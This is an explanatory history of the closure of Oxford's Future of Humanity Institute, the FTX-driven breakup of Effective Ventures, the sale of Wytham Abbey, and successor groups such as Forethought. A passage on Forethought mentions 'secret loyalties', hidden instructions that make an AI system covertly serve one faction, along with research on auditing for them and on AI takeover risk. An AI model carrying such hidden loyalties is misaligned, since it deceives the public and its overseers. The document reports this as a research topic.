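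Poor management would normally be a reason to replace a director, but the university closed the institute instead. The suspension could have shown whether relations improved without Bostrom, but the university would not talk to his staff, so nobody found out. The university may have thought that FHI could not continue under anyone else. According to Bostrom's *CV*, his professorship also ended in 2024. It is unclear whether Oxford wanted him to leave. He told Ough that he had had his "fill of academia".

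If the faculty's philosophers thought little of FHI's research, they had presumably done so for a long time, and they put up with the institute for fifteen years before the freeze. A long-standing dislike can't explain why they acted in 2020 or in 2023, but it may explain why so few people in the faculty seem to have defended FHI once it was in trouble. An academic with links to the faculty told Ough that paperwork had killed FHI while other institutes there survived, and wondered whether to find this amusing or terrifying.

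This explanation has the weakest evidence, because it rests on the impressions of outsiders and of people who had just lost their jobs. The new AI lab suggests that the faculty was willing to host research on big questions about the future. It may have disliked FHI's way of studying them, with few philosophers and little interest in publishing in journals.

Ord's word "over-determined" is probably too strong if it means that each cause alone would have been enough to close FHI. GPI attracted the same suspicions about effective altruism and survived, and a well-run FHI might have survived the email too. The causes seem to have reinforced one another. Bad relations slowed the paperwork and led to the freeze, the freeze deprived FHI of the people who could have repaired relations, and by the time the email appeared FHI had very few friends at Oxford. The dates suggest that the breakdown between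 Bostrom's management and the faculty's administration most likely started the decline, and that the email most likely ended FHI's last chance of a rescue.

### What only the university knows

Most of the remaining questions concern decisions that committees made in private.

| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did the faculty freeze hiring, and what would have persuaded it to stop? | Faculty board minutes and letters to FHI from 2020 |
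| Did the email affect the decision on contracts? | The full letter of 10 August 2023 and the faculty's correspondence over the following months |
| Who proposed the closure, and did anyone suggest a new director instead? | Papers of the faculty board and the Humanities Division from 2023 and 2024 |
| Was the faculty too short of staff to run FHI? | Its administrative posts and workload in 2023, including what it spent on GPI |
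| Could FHI have paid for its own administrators? | The accounts for its grants, including how much of the 2018 award it could still use |

The last two matter most for judging Oxford's explanation. If FHI still had several million pounds it could have spent on administrators, and the faculty would not let it hire them, the lack of capacity was largely the faculty's choice. If the money had gone, or the funder's terms no longer allowed that spending, the university's explanation becomes much easier to believe. Minutes would be less help in judging how much the philosophers' opinion of FHI's research mattered, since a committee is unlikely to record that it thinks poorly of a colleague's work.

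## 2022–2026: The charity is broken up and a second institute closes

CEA and 80,000 Hours, like FHI, were not separate legal entities. They were part of Effective Ventures (EV), the charity that used to share CEA's name. They had their own directors and donors, but EV employed their staff, held their money and signed their contracts. This caused them far less trouble than FHI had with its faculty, because EV's trustees broadly shared the projects' aims. It became a serious problem in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major donor, went bankrupt and all the projects shared the consequences.

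### One board for eleven projects

In January 2023 Effective Ventures described itself as a "fiscal sponsor", meaning a charity that lends its legal status to projects that have none. A new project can then accept donations and hire staff without first registering as a charity or finding trustees, and it can share lawyers and accountants with the charity's other projects. If a donor gives money for one project, the charity has to spend it on that project. But anyone who sues over that money sues the charity, which also holds the other projects' money.

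*Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, by Zach Robinson, lists the eleven projects EV had by November 2022, plus three people doing independent research. Besides CEA and 80,000 Hours, the projects included an AI policy institute, a magazine, an adviser to wealthy donors, an online fellowship for teenagers and a manor house. Robinson became head of EV's American sister charity in January 2023, and later also of CEA. The British and American charities had separate boards and a combined budget of more than $100 million.

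Neither charity had a chief executive, so volunteer trustees made the decisions. Robinson thinks they worked harder than most charity trustees but still had too little time for each project. A trustee who gave EV a full working day every week would have had about forty minutes for each of the eleven projects. The British charity's only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022. EV also had no policy for what to do if one project put the others at risk, for example by running out of money.

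### What FTX's collapse exposed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A court later sentenced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison. Two of EV's British trustees also had roles in FTX's giving. Nick Beckstead, who had earlier assessed Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI, GPI and CEA, was chief executive of the FTX Foundation. Will MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund.

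Some EV projects had already spent money that FTX had promised but not yet paid. EV had to cover this spending from its general funds, which were not set aside for any project, and FTX's collapse ended any hope of replacing the money. Robinson calls this embarrassing and a clear mistake. EV had also counted on receiving millions more over the following years. Now it had to worry that FTX's bankruptcy administrators would ask for the earlier gifts back.

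On its lawyers' advice, EV required staff and trustees to get central approval for public statements about FTX. It relaxed the rule in stages, most noticeably in February 2023. The shared structure had become awkward. Robinson said that MacAskill or CEA might have wanted to explain themselves to the movement, but a careless sentence could have helped the other side in a lawsuit against all eleven projects, most of which had nothing to gain from discussing FTX. The advice may well have been right, but Robinson accepts that the silence probably left some members feeling that EV was dismissing their concerns or hiding something.

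In December 2023, Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* announced that the two charities had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid about $4.2 million and the American one about $22.5 million. The money came either from FTX's gifts or from a donor who had agreed to this use, so the projects did not have to raise more.

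EV also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at EV knew about the fraud. EV has released only a short summary of the investigation, because publishing the details could expose people who spoke in confidence and weaken its legal protections. The finding does not settle whether EV's leaders should have been more suspicious. EV now checks the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson doubts that such checks would have uncovered the fraud at FTX, because that would probably have taken expert auditors.

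The damage extended beyond EV's finances to participation in CEA's programmes. *Building sustainable momentum* (Robinson and Howie, 2026) reports that participation fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025.

### What the Charity Commission found

On 19 November 2022, EV's British charity reported the FTX problem to the Charity Commission, the charity regulator for England and Wales, which opened a formal inquiry a month later. The Commission's *Charity Inquiry*, published on 22 May 2024, is the best independent account of how EV was run, because the Commission used its legal powers to get documents from the trustees and third parties.

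The Commission praised the trustees' handling of the crisis. The trustees set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 that the charity held from FTX and its affiliates, and asked the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", which protects people who need to deal with money they suspect is criminal. Beckstead and MacAskill took no part in decisions about FTX, and both later resigned from the board.

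The Charity Commission was more critical of how the charity had worked before the collapse. Trustees and staff had no formal training on conflicts of interest, and new trustees did not have to declare possible conflicts until October 2022, the month before FTX failed. It found that it was not always clear whether the two trustees were acting for EV or for the FTX Foundation. The charity had financial rules but did not always follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

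The Commission found no evidence of improper conduct or of unmanaged conflicts over FTX's gifts. This is reassuring, but a charity that did not ask its trustees about their interests would have less evidence of any conflicts.

In February 2023 the trustees reported a second matter, a safeguarding incident involving a former trustee that had happened before that person joined the board. They investigated and found no wider pattern. The Commission agreed that this was an isolated case but advised the charity to strengthen its new safeguarding policies.

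Effective Ventures welcomed the report, but a reader on the EA Forum found it frustrating that a movement partly based on criticising ineffective charities had lacked such basic controls. The criticism is fair because EV's projects advised other people on how to judge charities, even though growth explains why its own controls fell behind.

### Leaving one at a time

EV's trustees decided in November 2023, six months before the Commission's report, to move every project into its own legal entity. The Commission did not order the breakup. The trustees announced the plan in December and expected it to take one or two years. Robinson wrote that EV had helped new projects to start, but that FTX's collapse had made the downsides of centralisation much more obvious.

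A spin-out does not usually change a project's day-to-day work, but it takes a lot of effort. When the Centre for Effective Altruism announced its spin-out in January 2024, it expected to spend 12 to 24 months setting up legal structures, hiring staff and sorting out visas and intellectual property. Smaller projects left first. Most of the dates below come from the latest accounts of the Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), and the date for Giving What We Can comes from its own announcement.

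| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | Left on 31 August 2024 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Left on 15 November 2024 |
| Forethought | Left on 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | Left on 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial, the fellowship for teenagers | Left on 11 April 2025 |
| EA Funds | Merged with CEA on 1 July 2025, inside EV |
| CEA | Still part of EV in early 2026 |

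GovAI had now left two hosts. It had left the university in 2021, but EV was still legally responsible for it until November 2024.

CEA's plans to leave EV slipped several times. In April 2025, *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) set 1 July as the target for the two projects to merge and leave EV together. They merged on time but did not leave, and in early 2026 Robinson and Howie were aiming for a departure in early to mid-2026. By then CEA was the only project left in EV. When a reader asked why it should still bother to leave, CEA answered that EV's structure required one chief executive in Britain and another in America, while its own would need only one.

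Once independent, each project also has to do work that EV used to do for all of them. CEA's operations team grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025, and nine of CEA's new staff that year came from EV's central operations.

The merger goes against the general plan to decentralise. The organisation that runs the movement's main conferences, forum and local groups now also runs four grantmaking funds, including one for building the movement. The merger may still make the movement less dependent on a single donor, which was one of CEA's aims. The best sign of this so far is that the Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined.

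### Wytham Abbey

EV bought Wytham Abbey, a historic manor house near Oxford, on 1 April 2022 to host conferences and research retreats. Open Philanthropy gave EV £17 million for this, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). The property cost about £15 million, and most of the rest was presumably for running it.

None of this money came from FTX, but Alexander Berger, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, later wrote that FTX's huge promises had made money seem more plentiful and lowered Open Philanthropy's standard for grants like this one. Open Philanthropy and EV agreed in advance that Open Philanthropy could ask for the venue to be sold if it wasn't cost-effective enough.

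It made that request in 2024. The Open Philanthropy employee who had evaluated the project explained why in the discussion below Effective Ventures' closure notice. The Abbey saved money for events that would otherwise have hired a venue, made some extra events possible, and perhaps improved others by giving people a quiet place to stay and talk. The evaluator compared these benefits with the running costs, ignoring the purchase price, and found that the benefits no longer justified the spending. They would easily have justified it by the standard Open Philanthropy used before November 2022.

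The project spent £964,251 from its operating fund in the year to June 2024, although it closed at the end of April. One forum reader suggested twenty retreats a year as an example, which would put the cost of each at about £48,000. The same reader guessed that housing 25 people in Oxford for four nights might cost about $20,000. Savings on hotel bills therefore probably could not cover the Abbey's costs, so to be worthwhile it needed to host valuable events that would not have happened elsewhere.

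Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had sought the funding, admitted that he had underestimated staff and maintenance costs and that there were fewer excellent events than he had hoped. But he thought the project was improving. His best guess was that keeping it would look unwise by 2026 and quite wise by the early 2030s.

Other people thought Open Philanthropy was mainly protecting its reputation. The press and the public had mocked the Abbey as a "castle", and Berger regretted not foreseeing the harm to people who had nothing to do with it. Habryka, a commenter, argued that effective altruists should judge a building by the good it does rather than by how it looks. The evaluator replied that publicity was among the top ten considerations but not the top three. However, the evaluator also expected Open Philanthropy's leaders to be harder to convince than usual, and so probably spent less time looking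 for ways to save the project. Habryka therefore seems to have been partly right, although the numbers were already poor.

EV tried to sell the house at its original price in the summer of 2024, then cut the price sharply on the advice of property experts. It completed the sale on 11 November 2025 for £6 million, or £5.95 million according to Civil Society. EV had already written the property down to that value in its accounts for June 2025.

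| | £ million |
|---|---|
| Original cost | 15.05 |
| Ordinary depreciation since purchase | −0.45 |
| Impairment | −8.59 |
| Value on 30 June 2025 | 6.00 |

An impairment is the amount by which a charity writes down an asset when it no longer expects to recover its recorded value. EV did not pay out £8.6 million that year, because it had already spent the money in 2022. But it recovered only about 40% of what the house had cost.

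Habryka had predicted that EV would either leave the house empty for years or sell it at a huge loss. EV stopped hosting events there for about eighteen months and still made the loss. Selling looks reasonable, though some critics thought EV should have waited for a better price. If it had kept the house for five more years, spending £280,000 a year on upkeep (roughly what it spent in the year to June 2025) and giving up a 5% annual return on £6 million, it would have needed to sell for about £9.2 million to break even, a price rise of more than half.

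EV also had little cash to spare. In June 2024 it had £43.3 million in total, but £27.8 million was for purposes donors had chosen, and most of the rest was the house. Its free reserves, the money it could spend as it liked, were minus £1.3 million. EV first said it would give the proceeds of the sale to high-impact charities. In May 2024 it added that some would pay for its own general costs, and that it considered itself such a charity.

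### The end of the Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, fifteen months after FHI. It gave no reason in its closing notice. It said interested researchers would continue many parts of its work, and invited readers to sign up for news of any future projects with the same mission.

There is no good evidence that the faculty treated GPI as it had treated FHI. GPI hired people to work on AI and psychology in its later years, while FHI could hire almost nobody after 2020. GPI also had no scandal like Bostrom's email, and none of its former staff are known to have described a long fight over paperwork.

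Eva Vivalt, who resigned as director for personal reasons some time before the closure, gave the closest thing to an insider's explanation. Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI, was to take over as acting director. Vivalt wrote at the time that money was harder to get than before, though GPI had other funders besides Open Philanthropy. GPI had also begun to run one of its fellowships less often, though mainly because it took so much of the researchers' time.

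Vivalt expected GPI to have most of its influence through academics elsewhere. Professors have to work where they can find permanent jobs, and universities rarely want several people with the same speciality. An institute of junior researchers on short contracts can bring these professors together but cannot employ most of them. Vivalt saw it as a sign of success that academics at other universities now did most of the research. Vivalt was explaining how GPI planned to continue, although the same point could be a reason to close an institute that had done its job.

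Money may have been part of the reason, as Open Philanthropy recommended its last listed awards to GPI in October 2023. But GPI does not seem to have simply run out of cash. EV's separate fund for it still held £268,159 in June 2025, down from £760,174 a year earlier. EV spent only £4,213 of the difference and recorded the other £487,802 as negative income. EV records some internal charges this way, but a sum this large looks more like money that it returned to a donor or passed on.

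EV's fund for FHI had emptied in a similar way the year FHI closed. The fund started that year with £249,403. EV spent £70,689 of it and recorded the rest as negative income. If EV was clearing out GPI's fund for the same reason, somebody had decided before July 2025 to close GPI. That would not show whether the funder, the university or GPI itself made the decision.

### Separate boards and the same main donor

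EV's British charity had an income of £31.7 million in the year to June 2024 and £12.1 million in the year after. Lower income for 80,000 Hours, GovAI, Non-Trivial and Giving What We Can's donation platform, which were all leaving the charity, accounted for about £15.3 million of the £19.6 million fall. Donors could give to the new organisations instead. The departures also reduced the average number of staff from 109 to 68.

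The trustees wrote in January 2026 that EV still depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding. Open Philanthropy gave £7.1 million in the year to June 2025, 59% of the total, compared with £14.4 million, or 45%, the year before. Its share rose mainly because the earlier total included £8.4 million that people gave through Giving What We Can's platform, mostly for other charities. Excluding the platform's income, Open Philanthropy's share barely changed, from about 62% to 63%.

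Eli Rose, one of EV's three trustees, also worked at Open Philanthropy and had significant influence over some of its grants to EV's projects. FTX had a similar link to the board in 2022, when two trustees had roles in its giving. EV now has a register of interests and discloses Rose's job in its accounts, so people can see the conflict. But a trustee who helps decide how much money a charity gets will find it hard to be fully independent when judging how it spends that money.

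The new boards are legally separate but draw on many of the same people. When 80,000 Hours left EV, it set up two entities, one with five board members and the other with three. CEA's chief operating officer, a former EV trustee, joined both boards. The other two members of the smaller board were EV's chief lawyer, who was about to move to CEA, and the chief operating officer of Longview Philanthropy, a former EV project. The other four members of the larger board came from Open Philanthropy, the British government's AI Security Institute, a forecasting institute and an AI testing organisation. People from outside EV's old circle therefore had a majority on the larger board, even if Open Philanthropy is counted as part of that circle, but no seats on the smaller one.

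These boards can now hire people, turn down donors and speak in public without asking the trustees of a dozen other projects. If a donor to 80,000 Hours turns out to be a fraud, GovAI should not have to help with the legal costs or stay silent. But if Open Philanthropy stopped supporting this kind of work, every organisation that still relied on it would be short of money at the same time.

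## 2024–2026: What remains in Oxford

The projects that left Effective Ventures have separate boards, but some of their staff still eat lunch in the same cafeteria. FHI, GPI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the statistics website Our World in Data all used to be based in Trajan House. CEA now runs the building and shares it mainly with Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of superintelligent AI. A few people from other organisations also have desks there, including 80,000 Hours, the Future of Life Institute, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

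The university once leased half of the building. CEA now decides who gets a desk there, and people from Coefficient Giving can work a few doors from people who may need its funding.

In a 2026 notice to prospective tenants, the building's manager credited research in Oxford with the concept of existential risk, longtermism and the field of AI governance. The claim about existential risk is doubtful. By Ough's account, Bostrom was studying existential risks as early as 2001 and had arrived in Oxford by 2003, so he may well have had the idea elsewhere. The claims about longtermism and AI governance are stronger. The manager also welcomed newer topics such as "post-AGI flourishing", or how people could live well once AI can do nearly all mental work.

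### CEA after the decline

Trajan House is a small part of CEA's work. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2026) puts its operating costs for 2025 at $21.8 million. About $1.3 million of this went to Trajan House and EA Funds, which it took over that summer, excluding the grants the funds paid out. CEA's staff grew from 42 to 66 during the year, but thirteen of the new staff transferred from Effective Ventures' central operations or from EA Funds, so the movement as a whole gained fewer jobs than CEA did.

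CEA wants the movement to grow, improve its reputation and rely on more donors. For 2025 it aimed to increase participation in its programmes by 7.5–10%, and it achieved at least twice that. It ran nine EA Summits, up from three, revived student groups at several universities, including Stanford, and held its largest EA Global conference so far. Its target for 2026 is only 10–15%, because it wants to spend the year preparing for much faster growth from 2027.

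The movement's reputation has been harder to improve. CEA planned to have seven people working on communications by the end of 2025 but had three, partly because the damaged reputation made some candidates nervous. It was also bracing for a Netflix series about FTX.

CEA could in principle direct a good deal of money towards existential risk through its four grantmaking funds, but in early 2026 only the Animal Welfare Fund was fully active. The other three, including the Long-Term Future Fund, were in "maintenance mode" until CEA could find full-time leaders for them. The new director of EA Funds, Loic Watine, came from Innovations for Poverty Action, which tests anti-poverty programmes.

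### Forethought

Will MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar started Forethought in mid-2024, shortly after FHI closed. They built it from the old Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, whose fellowships had ended, and kept the name because they could not find one they liked better. Forethought is a non-profit company with no formal tie to the university.

Ough writes that some of FHI's "old band", including Toby Ord and Fin Moorhouse, got back together there. Forethought's staff list only partly supports this, since neither man is among the fourteen people named on its *About us* page. Moorhouse was a research fellow there in April 2026, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse* page, and Forethought's *Careers* page mentions Ord and FHI's Eric Drexler as outside collaborators. MacAskill was at GPI until 2025, according to the *Nonprofits*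 page of his website, and Dalton, the director, used to run CEA. Forethought's leaders therefore have at least as much history with the movement's charities as with FHI.

Forethought works more like FHI. Its researchers choose most of their own topics and usually publish reports on its website. They take ideas such as nanotechnology and the simulation hypothesis seriously, and in September 2026 Forethought published an essay on using superintelligent surveillance to prevent "galactic anarchy". On its *Donate* page, where flattering quotations are to be expected, Forethought quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calling it "basically a spiritual successor" to FHI and to a former research team at Open Philanthropy.

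GPI has less of a successor in the building, because Forethought writes mainly for AI companies, think tanks and policymakers, not academic journals. Some of GPI's philosophical work continues there. In June 2026, MacAskill and Elliott Thornley published a paper on risk-averse AI, according to Forethought's *William MacAskill* page.

Leaving the university made hiring much easier. FHI had been bound by university salary rules. Forethought's 2026 job advertisement, *Operations Associate / Manager*, offered £75,000–100,000 for a post in Oxford open to new graduates, and Forethought planned to make offers about seven weeks after applications closed. At the time, it had 15 staff and had renovated an office for 15 people in Trajan House. It also has desks in Berkeley, California.

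It has no doctoral students, so it has fewer ways to train people than FHI did. Some of its researchers mentor trainees through MATS, a programme for people entering AI safety. It also planned to pilot an "incubation" programme in 2026, which would recruit people to found new organisations based on its research.

### Who pays for Forethought

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set out a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million for about 16 if Forethought could raise enough to expand. Both budgets come to just under $320,000 per person, including events and overheads. The smaller one is roughly £3 million, about three-quarters of what FHI received in its first decade, before adjusting for inflation. But Forethought has well under half the staff that FHI had at its peak.

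When it made this appeal, Forethought had enough money to last until mid-December 2026. It sought another $3.9 million to expand and to operate until June 2027. It was still hiring in mid-2026, so the appeal probably went fairly well.

Private individuals fund Forethought. At its launch it relied on two wealthy donors, whom it did not name. Longview and Coefficient Giving have since evaluated it and now recommend it to donors in their networks. The forum post *Forethought has room for more funding* explains that Forethought looks mostly to "highly-aligned private donors" because its work is so unusual.

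Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave FHI most of its later money directly. It has less control over Forethought, because each donor can ignore its recommendation. Still, many would probably reconsider if Coefficient Giving withdrew the recommendation, and a small group that depends on like-minded donors has little financial reason to reach conclusions those donors would dislike. Outsiders also cannot check for conflicts of interest without knowing who the donors are.

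### Forethought's influence and its critics

80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentrations of power second in its latest list of world problems, and has told Forethought that Forethought's research was one of the main influences on the ranking. FHI's researchers had influenced 80,000 Hours' priorities more than a decade earlier. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, so it already had close ties to Forethought.

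Forethought also reports advising staff at leading AI companies on how to prevent AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. One danger is a "secret loyalty", a hidden instruction that makes an AI system serve one person or faction while appearing to serve everyone. Forethought wants companies to develop ways to audit their models for secret loyalties. It also says its research led Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, to create a fund for safe AI. Forethought made these claims about its influence while asking for donations.

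In *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, a Forethought researcher worried that the group was "a bit of an echo chamber", whose members had unusual and very similar views about the future, and hoped that people who disagreed would apply. The researcher also felt at times that they were just writing Google documents that might never lead to anything, much the same worry that FHI's staff had in 2019. Forethought says it has no house views and encourages its staff to publish work that colleagues dispute. That should help, but FHI was also very open to argument, and Sandberg still thought its shared assumptions had needed more challenge.

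### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse set out much of Forethought's agenda in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could bring so much new technology, so quickly, that people would make disastrous and irreversible decisions, even if the AI were "aligned", meaning that it did what we wanted. They reject the view that everything depends on alignment, which holds that a misaligned superintelligence would take power from us for good and an aligned one would solve all our other problems.

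Their case starts with growth rates. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. To estimate how fast AI's research effort is growing, they combine three trends. The computing power used to train the largest models has been rising about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, which together give a more than tenfold increase. The computing power available for running the models grows another 2.5-fold, bringing their estimate to at least 25-fold a year. That is an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the growth rate for human researchers.

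This makes little difference while AI does only a small share of the world's research. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as humans do, and that amount grows fivefold a year. It would reach 5% after one year, 25% after two, and 125% after three. From then on, AI would account for most of the growth in total research effort.

Research has diminishing returns because researchers duplicate one another's work and make the easiest discoveries first. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for both effects with a standard economic model, in which technology grows at a rate proportional to *S*^0.75 × *A*^−2.4, where *S* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. In the long run, technology grows about 0.31 times as fast as research effort (0.75 divided by 2.4), so if research effort grows 4% a year, technology grows 1.25% a year.

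For technology to advance ten times as fast, making a century of progress in a decade, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold at the start (21.5^0.75 is 10) and then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. After ten years, it will be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 620 times its original level.

Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop getting bigger and other improvements slow down. Once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. According to the model, that would produce over three hundred years' worth of progress. Growth of about twofold a year would be enough for a century's worth, so the argument could hold even if these figures are far off.

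The weaker assumption is that thinking can replace everything else research needs. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even unlimited thinking can only double its speed. For the project to go ten times faster, the waiting must take less than a tenth of the original time. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug trials and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics or computer science, but argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so a few slow ones need not slow the rest. Better planning could also reduce the number of experiments. The forecast is easier to believe for software than for medicine, and the overall figure depends on how much of the world's technology needs slow physical work.

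### Why aligned AI might not be enough

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening in ten years. The United States drops the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Technology has sped up, but the people deciding what to do with it think no faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that with only 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

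The problems they expect include AI takeover, new biological weapons, dictatorships that no longer need human soldiers or officials, and disputes over the rights of digital minds or the ownership of resources in space. An aligned superintelligence could help with many of these, but some will arrive before it does. Others must be settled by agreement before anyone knows who will come out ahead. For example, countries might agree now to share power over advanced AI, but whichever country wins the race will have much less reason to agree.

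Much of this list would have been familiar at FHI. Greaves and MacAskill, in their case for longtermism, also looked for moments when the world might enter a lasting state, good or bad. But the newer argument needs fewer assumptions about the far future, because it concerns decisions that people now alive may have to make and live with. Someone who gives no weight to the 10^24 lives in the longtermism paper could still accept most of the newer argument. Forethought also asks who would control the technology, which brings it somewhat closer to Cremer and Kemp, who wanted the field to pay more attention to power.

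### The superintelligence programme in physics

FHI's senior staff had hoped to move the institute to Oxford's physics faculty. In January 2025, nine months after the closure, Sandberg gave a talk there on the past and future of AI, as Oxford's Department of Physics announced in *Theoretical Physics Colloquium* (2025). By early 2026 he was leading research for a programme called Technology, Computation and Superintelligence, directed by the Oxford physicist Shivaji Sondhi. Ord and Bostrom are two of its six senior affiliates.

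The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme superficially resembles FHI but is very small. Its website describes it as a "programme of inquiry" that works through small-group discussions. The site names two people who run it, Sondhi and Sandberg, along with six advisers and the affiliates, most of whom have jobs elsewhere. It lists no other employees, scholarships or vacancies, and gives no budget or source of funds. Its web address is outside the university's domain. The programme has a physics professor in charge and uses Oxford's name, but there is no public sign that it is an institute with the power to hire.

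The programme held 14 discussions between late February and the end of October 2026. Bostrom spoke about finding a purpose after superintelligence, and Sandberg and an engineer from Luxembourg discussed putting data centres in orbit. The economist Anton Korinek, of Anthropic, spoke about the economics of AI. Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese ambassador and one of the programme's advisers, spoke about using AI in civic life. The physicist David Deutsch discussed the limitations of large language models, so the series was not limited to people who expect the present approach to lead to superintelligence.

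The programme also offers to brief "decision makers and thought leaders", which could have some influence, as FHI's briefings did. It has brought some of FHI's best-known researchers back together under Oxford's name, but it lacks most of what made FHI an institute, including the means to pay dozens of people to work on a question for years.

### The Human-Centered AI Lab

The philosophy faculty chose Philipp Koralus, whom it already knew, to lead its new AI lab. Koralus studies how people reason and, according to the HAI Lab, had been on the university's faculty for 11 years. Ough points out that the lab's staff were new compared with FHI's.

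Oxford's Humanities Division, in *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, describes the lab's aim as a "philosophy-to-code pipeline". The Faculty of Philosophy, in its own piece of the same title, compares this to the long-established route from philosophy to law. Philosophers' ideas about rights and responsibility have shaped legal systems, and the lab wants ideas about reason and human flourishing to shape software similarly. One project is a software package based on a theory that people reason by trying to answer questions. Another tests whether language models reason as people do. These projects would have interested FHI's researchers, but the institute was more concerned with human survival.

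The lab depends on a single donor too. The Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord, funds it, according to Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024). McCord told the University of Oxford that Cosmos had also endowed Koralus's professorship. An endowment can fund a post indefinitely, whereas most of FHI's posts depended on grants that ran out after a few years.

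McCord also helps teach the lab's students. The reading for the Cosmos Institute's *2025 Oxford Seminar* included Tocqueville on the despotism that democratic nations should fear. In the last session, McCord, Koralus and the lab's staff helped participants plan summer projects, for which they could request Cosmos Institute grants. One donor therefore pays for the professor, helps choose what students read and funds some of their later work. Cremer and Kemp had complained about a similar but far larger concentration of influence among longtermists.

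The lab is on good terms with at least one AI company. It invited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, to give its 2026 lecture and then talk with McCord on stage, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture*.

### Other centres and other views

The lab is part of the Institute for Ethics in AI. According to his University of Oxford profile, *Professor Edward Harcourt*, the institute's director has spent most of his career on ethics and the philosophy of mind, and argues that thinking about machines is also a way of thinking about ourselves. The institute has a fellowship programme, announced in *Revolutionising AI Ethics*. *Institute launches new Oxford Executive Programme in Ethical AI Leadership* describes a three-day course, planned for November 2026, for senior leaders who decide how their organisations use AI.

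The Oxford Martin School, where FHI began, now has an AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) that trains researchers. In its autumn 2025 newsletter, AIGI welcomed seven doctoral students in technical AI governance, which develops practical methods for checking and enforcing rules on AI. It also hired a postdoctoral researcher whose thesis was about cause and effect in quantum networks. FHI liked unusual backgrounds of this kind.

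AIGI works on AI governance, one of FHI's old subjects, and is not a rival to FHI's ideas. It sits in a part of the university where people were already used to working across faculties. Ord now works at the Martin School, and OxTalks, the university's events listing, named him as a speaker at AIGI's annual social in November 2025.

The university is also preparing a taught master's degree in AI governance. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford MSc tackles the challenges of governing AI* (2026) announced the course in October. The Faculty of Law, in *Faculty of Law and DPIR launch new MSc*, says it will run the one-year course with the Department of Politics and International Relations and expects the first students in 2027–28. They will study accountability, fairness and democratic oversight, learn some computing, and work in groups on a practical problem. Rebecca Williams, a law professor,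 and Ben Ansell, a political scientist, will direct the course. Neither worked at FHI or GPI. Graduates may well work on the most advanced AI systems, but they will probably learn to see them first as a problem for law and democratic government.

Some Oxford scholars are openly critical of talk about existential risk. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote *No need to wait for the future* in response to warnings from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They warned against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science" and said people should concentrate on today's problems. AI has advanced so far since then that the comparison with science fiction is much less convincing now, but their concern about present harms doesn't depend on it.

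By 2026, AI companies were warning about the dangers of their own products. In *AI's existential crisis*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued that the public funds and fuels this technology and should demand more in return than promises of economic growth. Someone worried about extinction could agree, because a company that believes its product might kill everyone owes people a better explanation than higher national income.

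### Who has money and places to offer

These groups differ a great deal in how much they can offer someone who wants to work on AI or existential risk.

| | Grants for others | Jobs and training |
|---|---|---|
| CEA | Four funds, three of them in maintenance mode in early 2026 | 66 staff, plus conferences, courses and local groups |
| Forethought | None announced | 15 staff, mentoring and a planned incubator |
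| Superintelligence programme in physics | None announced | None advertised |
| Human-Centered AI Lab | Help with applications to its donor | Fellows and a student seminar |
| Institute for Ethics in AI | None announced | Fellows and a short course for executives |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | None announced | Postdoctoral researchers and seven new doctoral students in 2025 |
| MSc in Law, Governance and AI | None announced | Master's students from 2027–28 |

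Only the physics programme does little more than hold discussions. Mittelstadt and Wachter's articles also contribute to public debate, though both are professors and can influence the field through their other research.

Most of what the effective altruist groups can offer is now outside the university. A graduate who wants to work on FHI's old questions full time can apply to Forethought, but Forethought does not offer doctorates. The university still has places for doctoral students, and its governance initiative is closest to FHI in subject. People with different interests now control the new professorship in philosophy and AI, and will control admission to the master's course.

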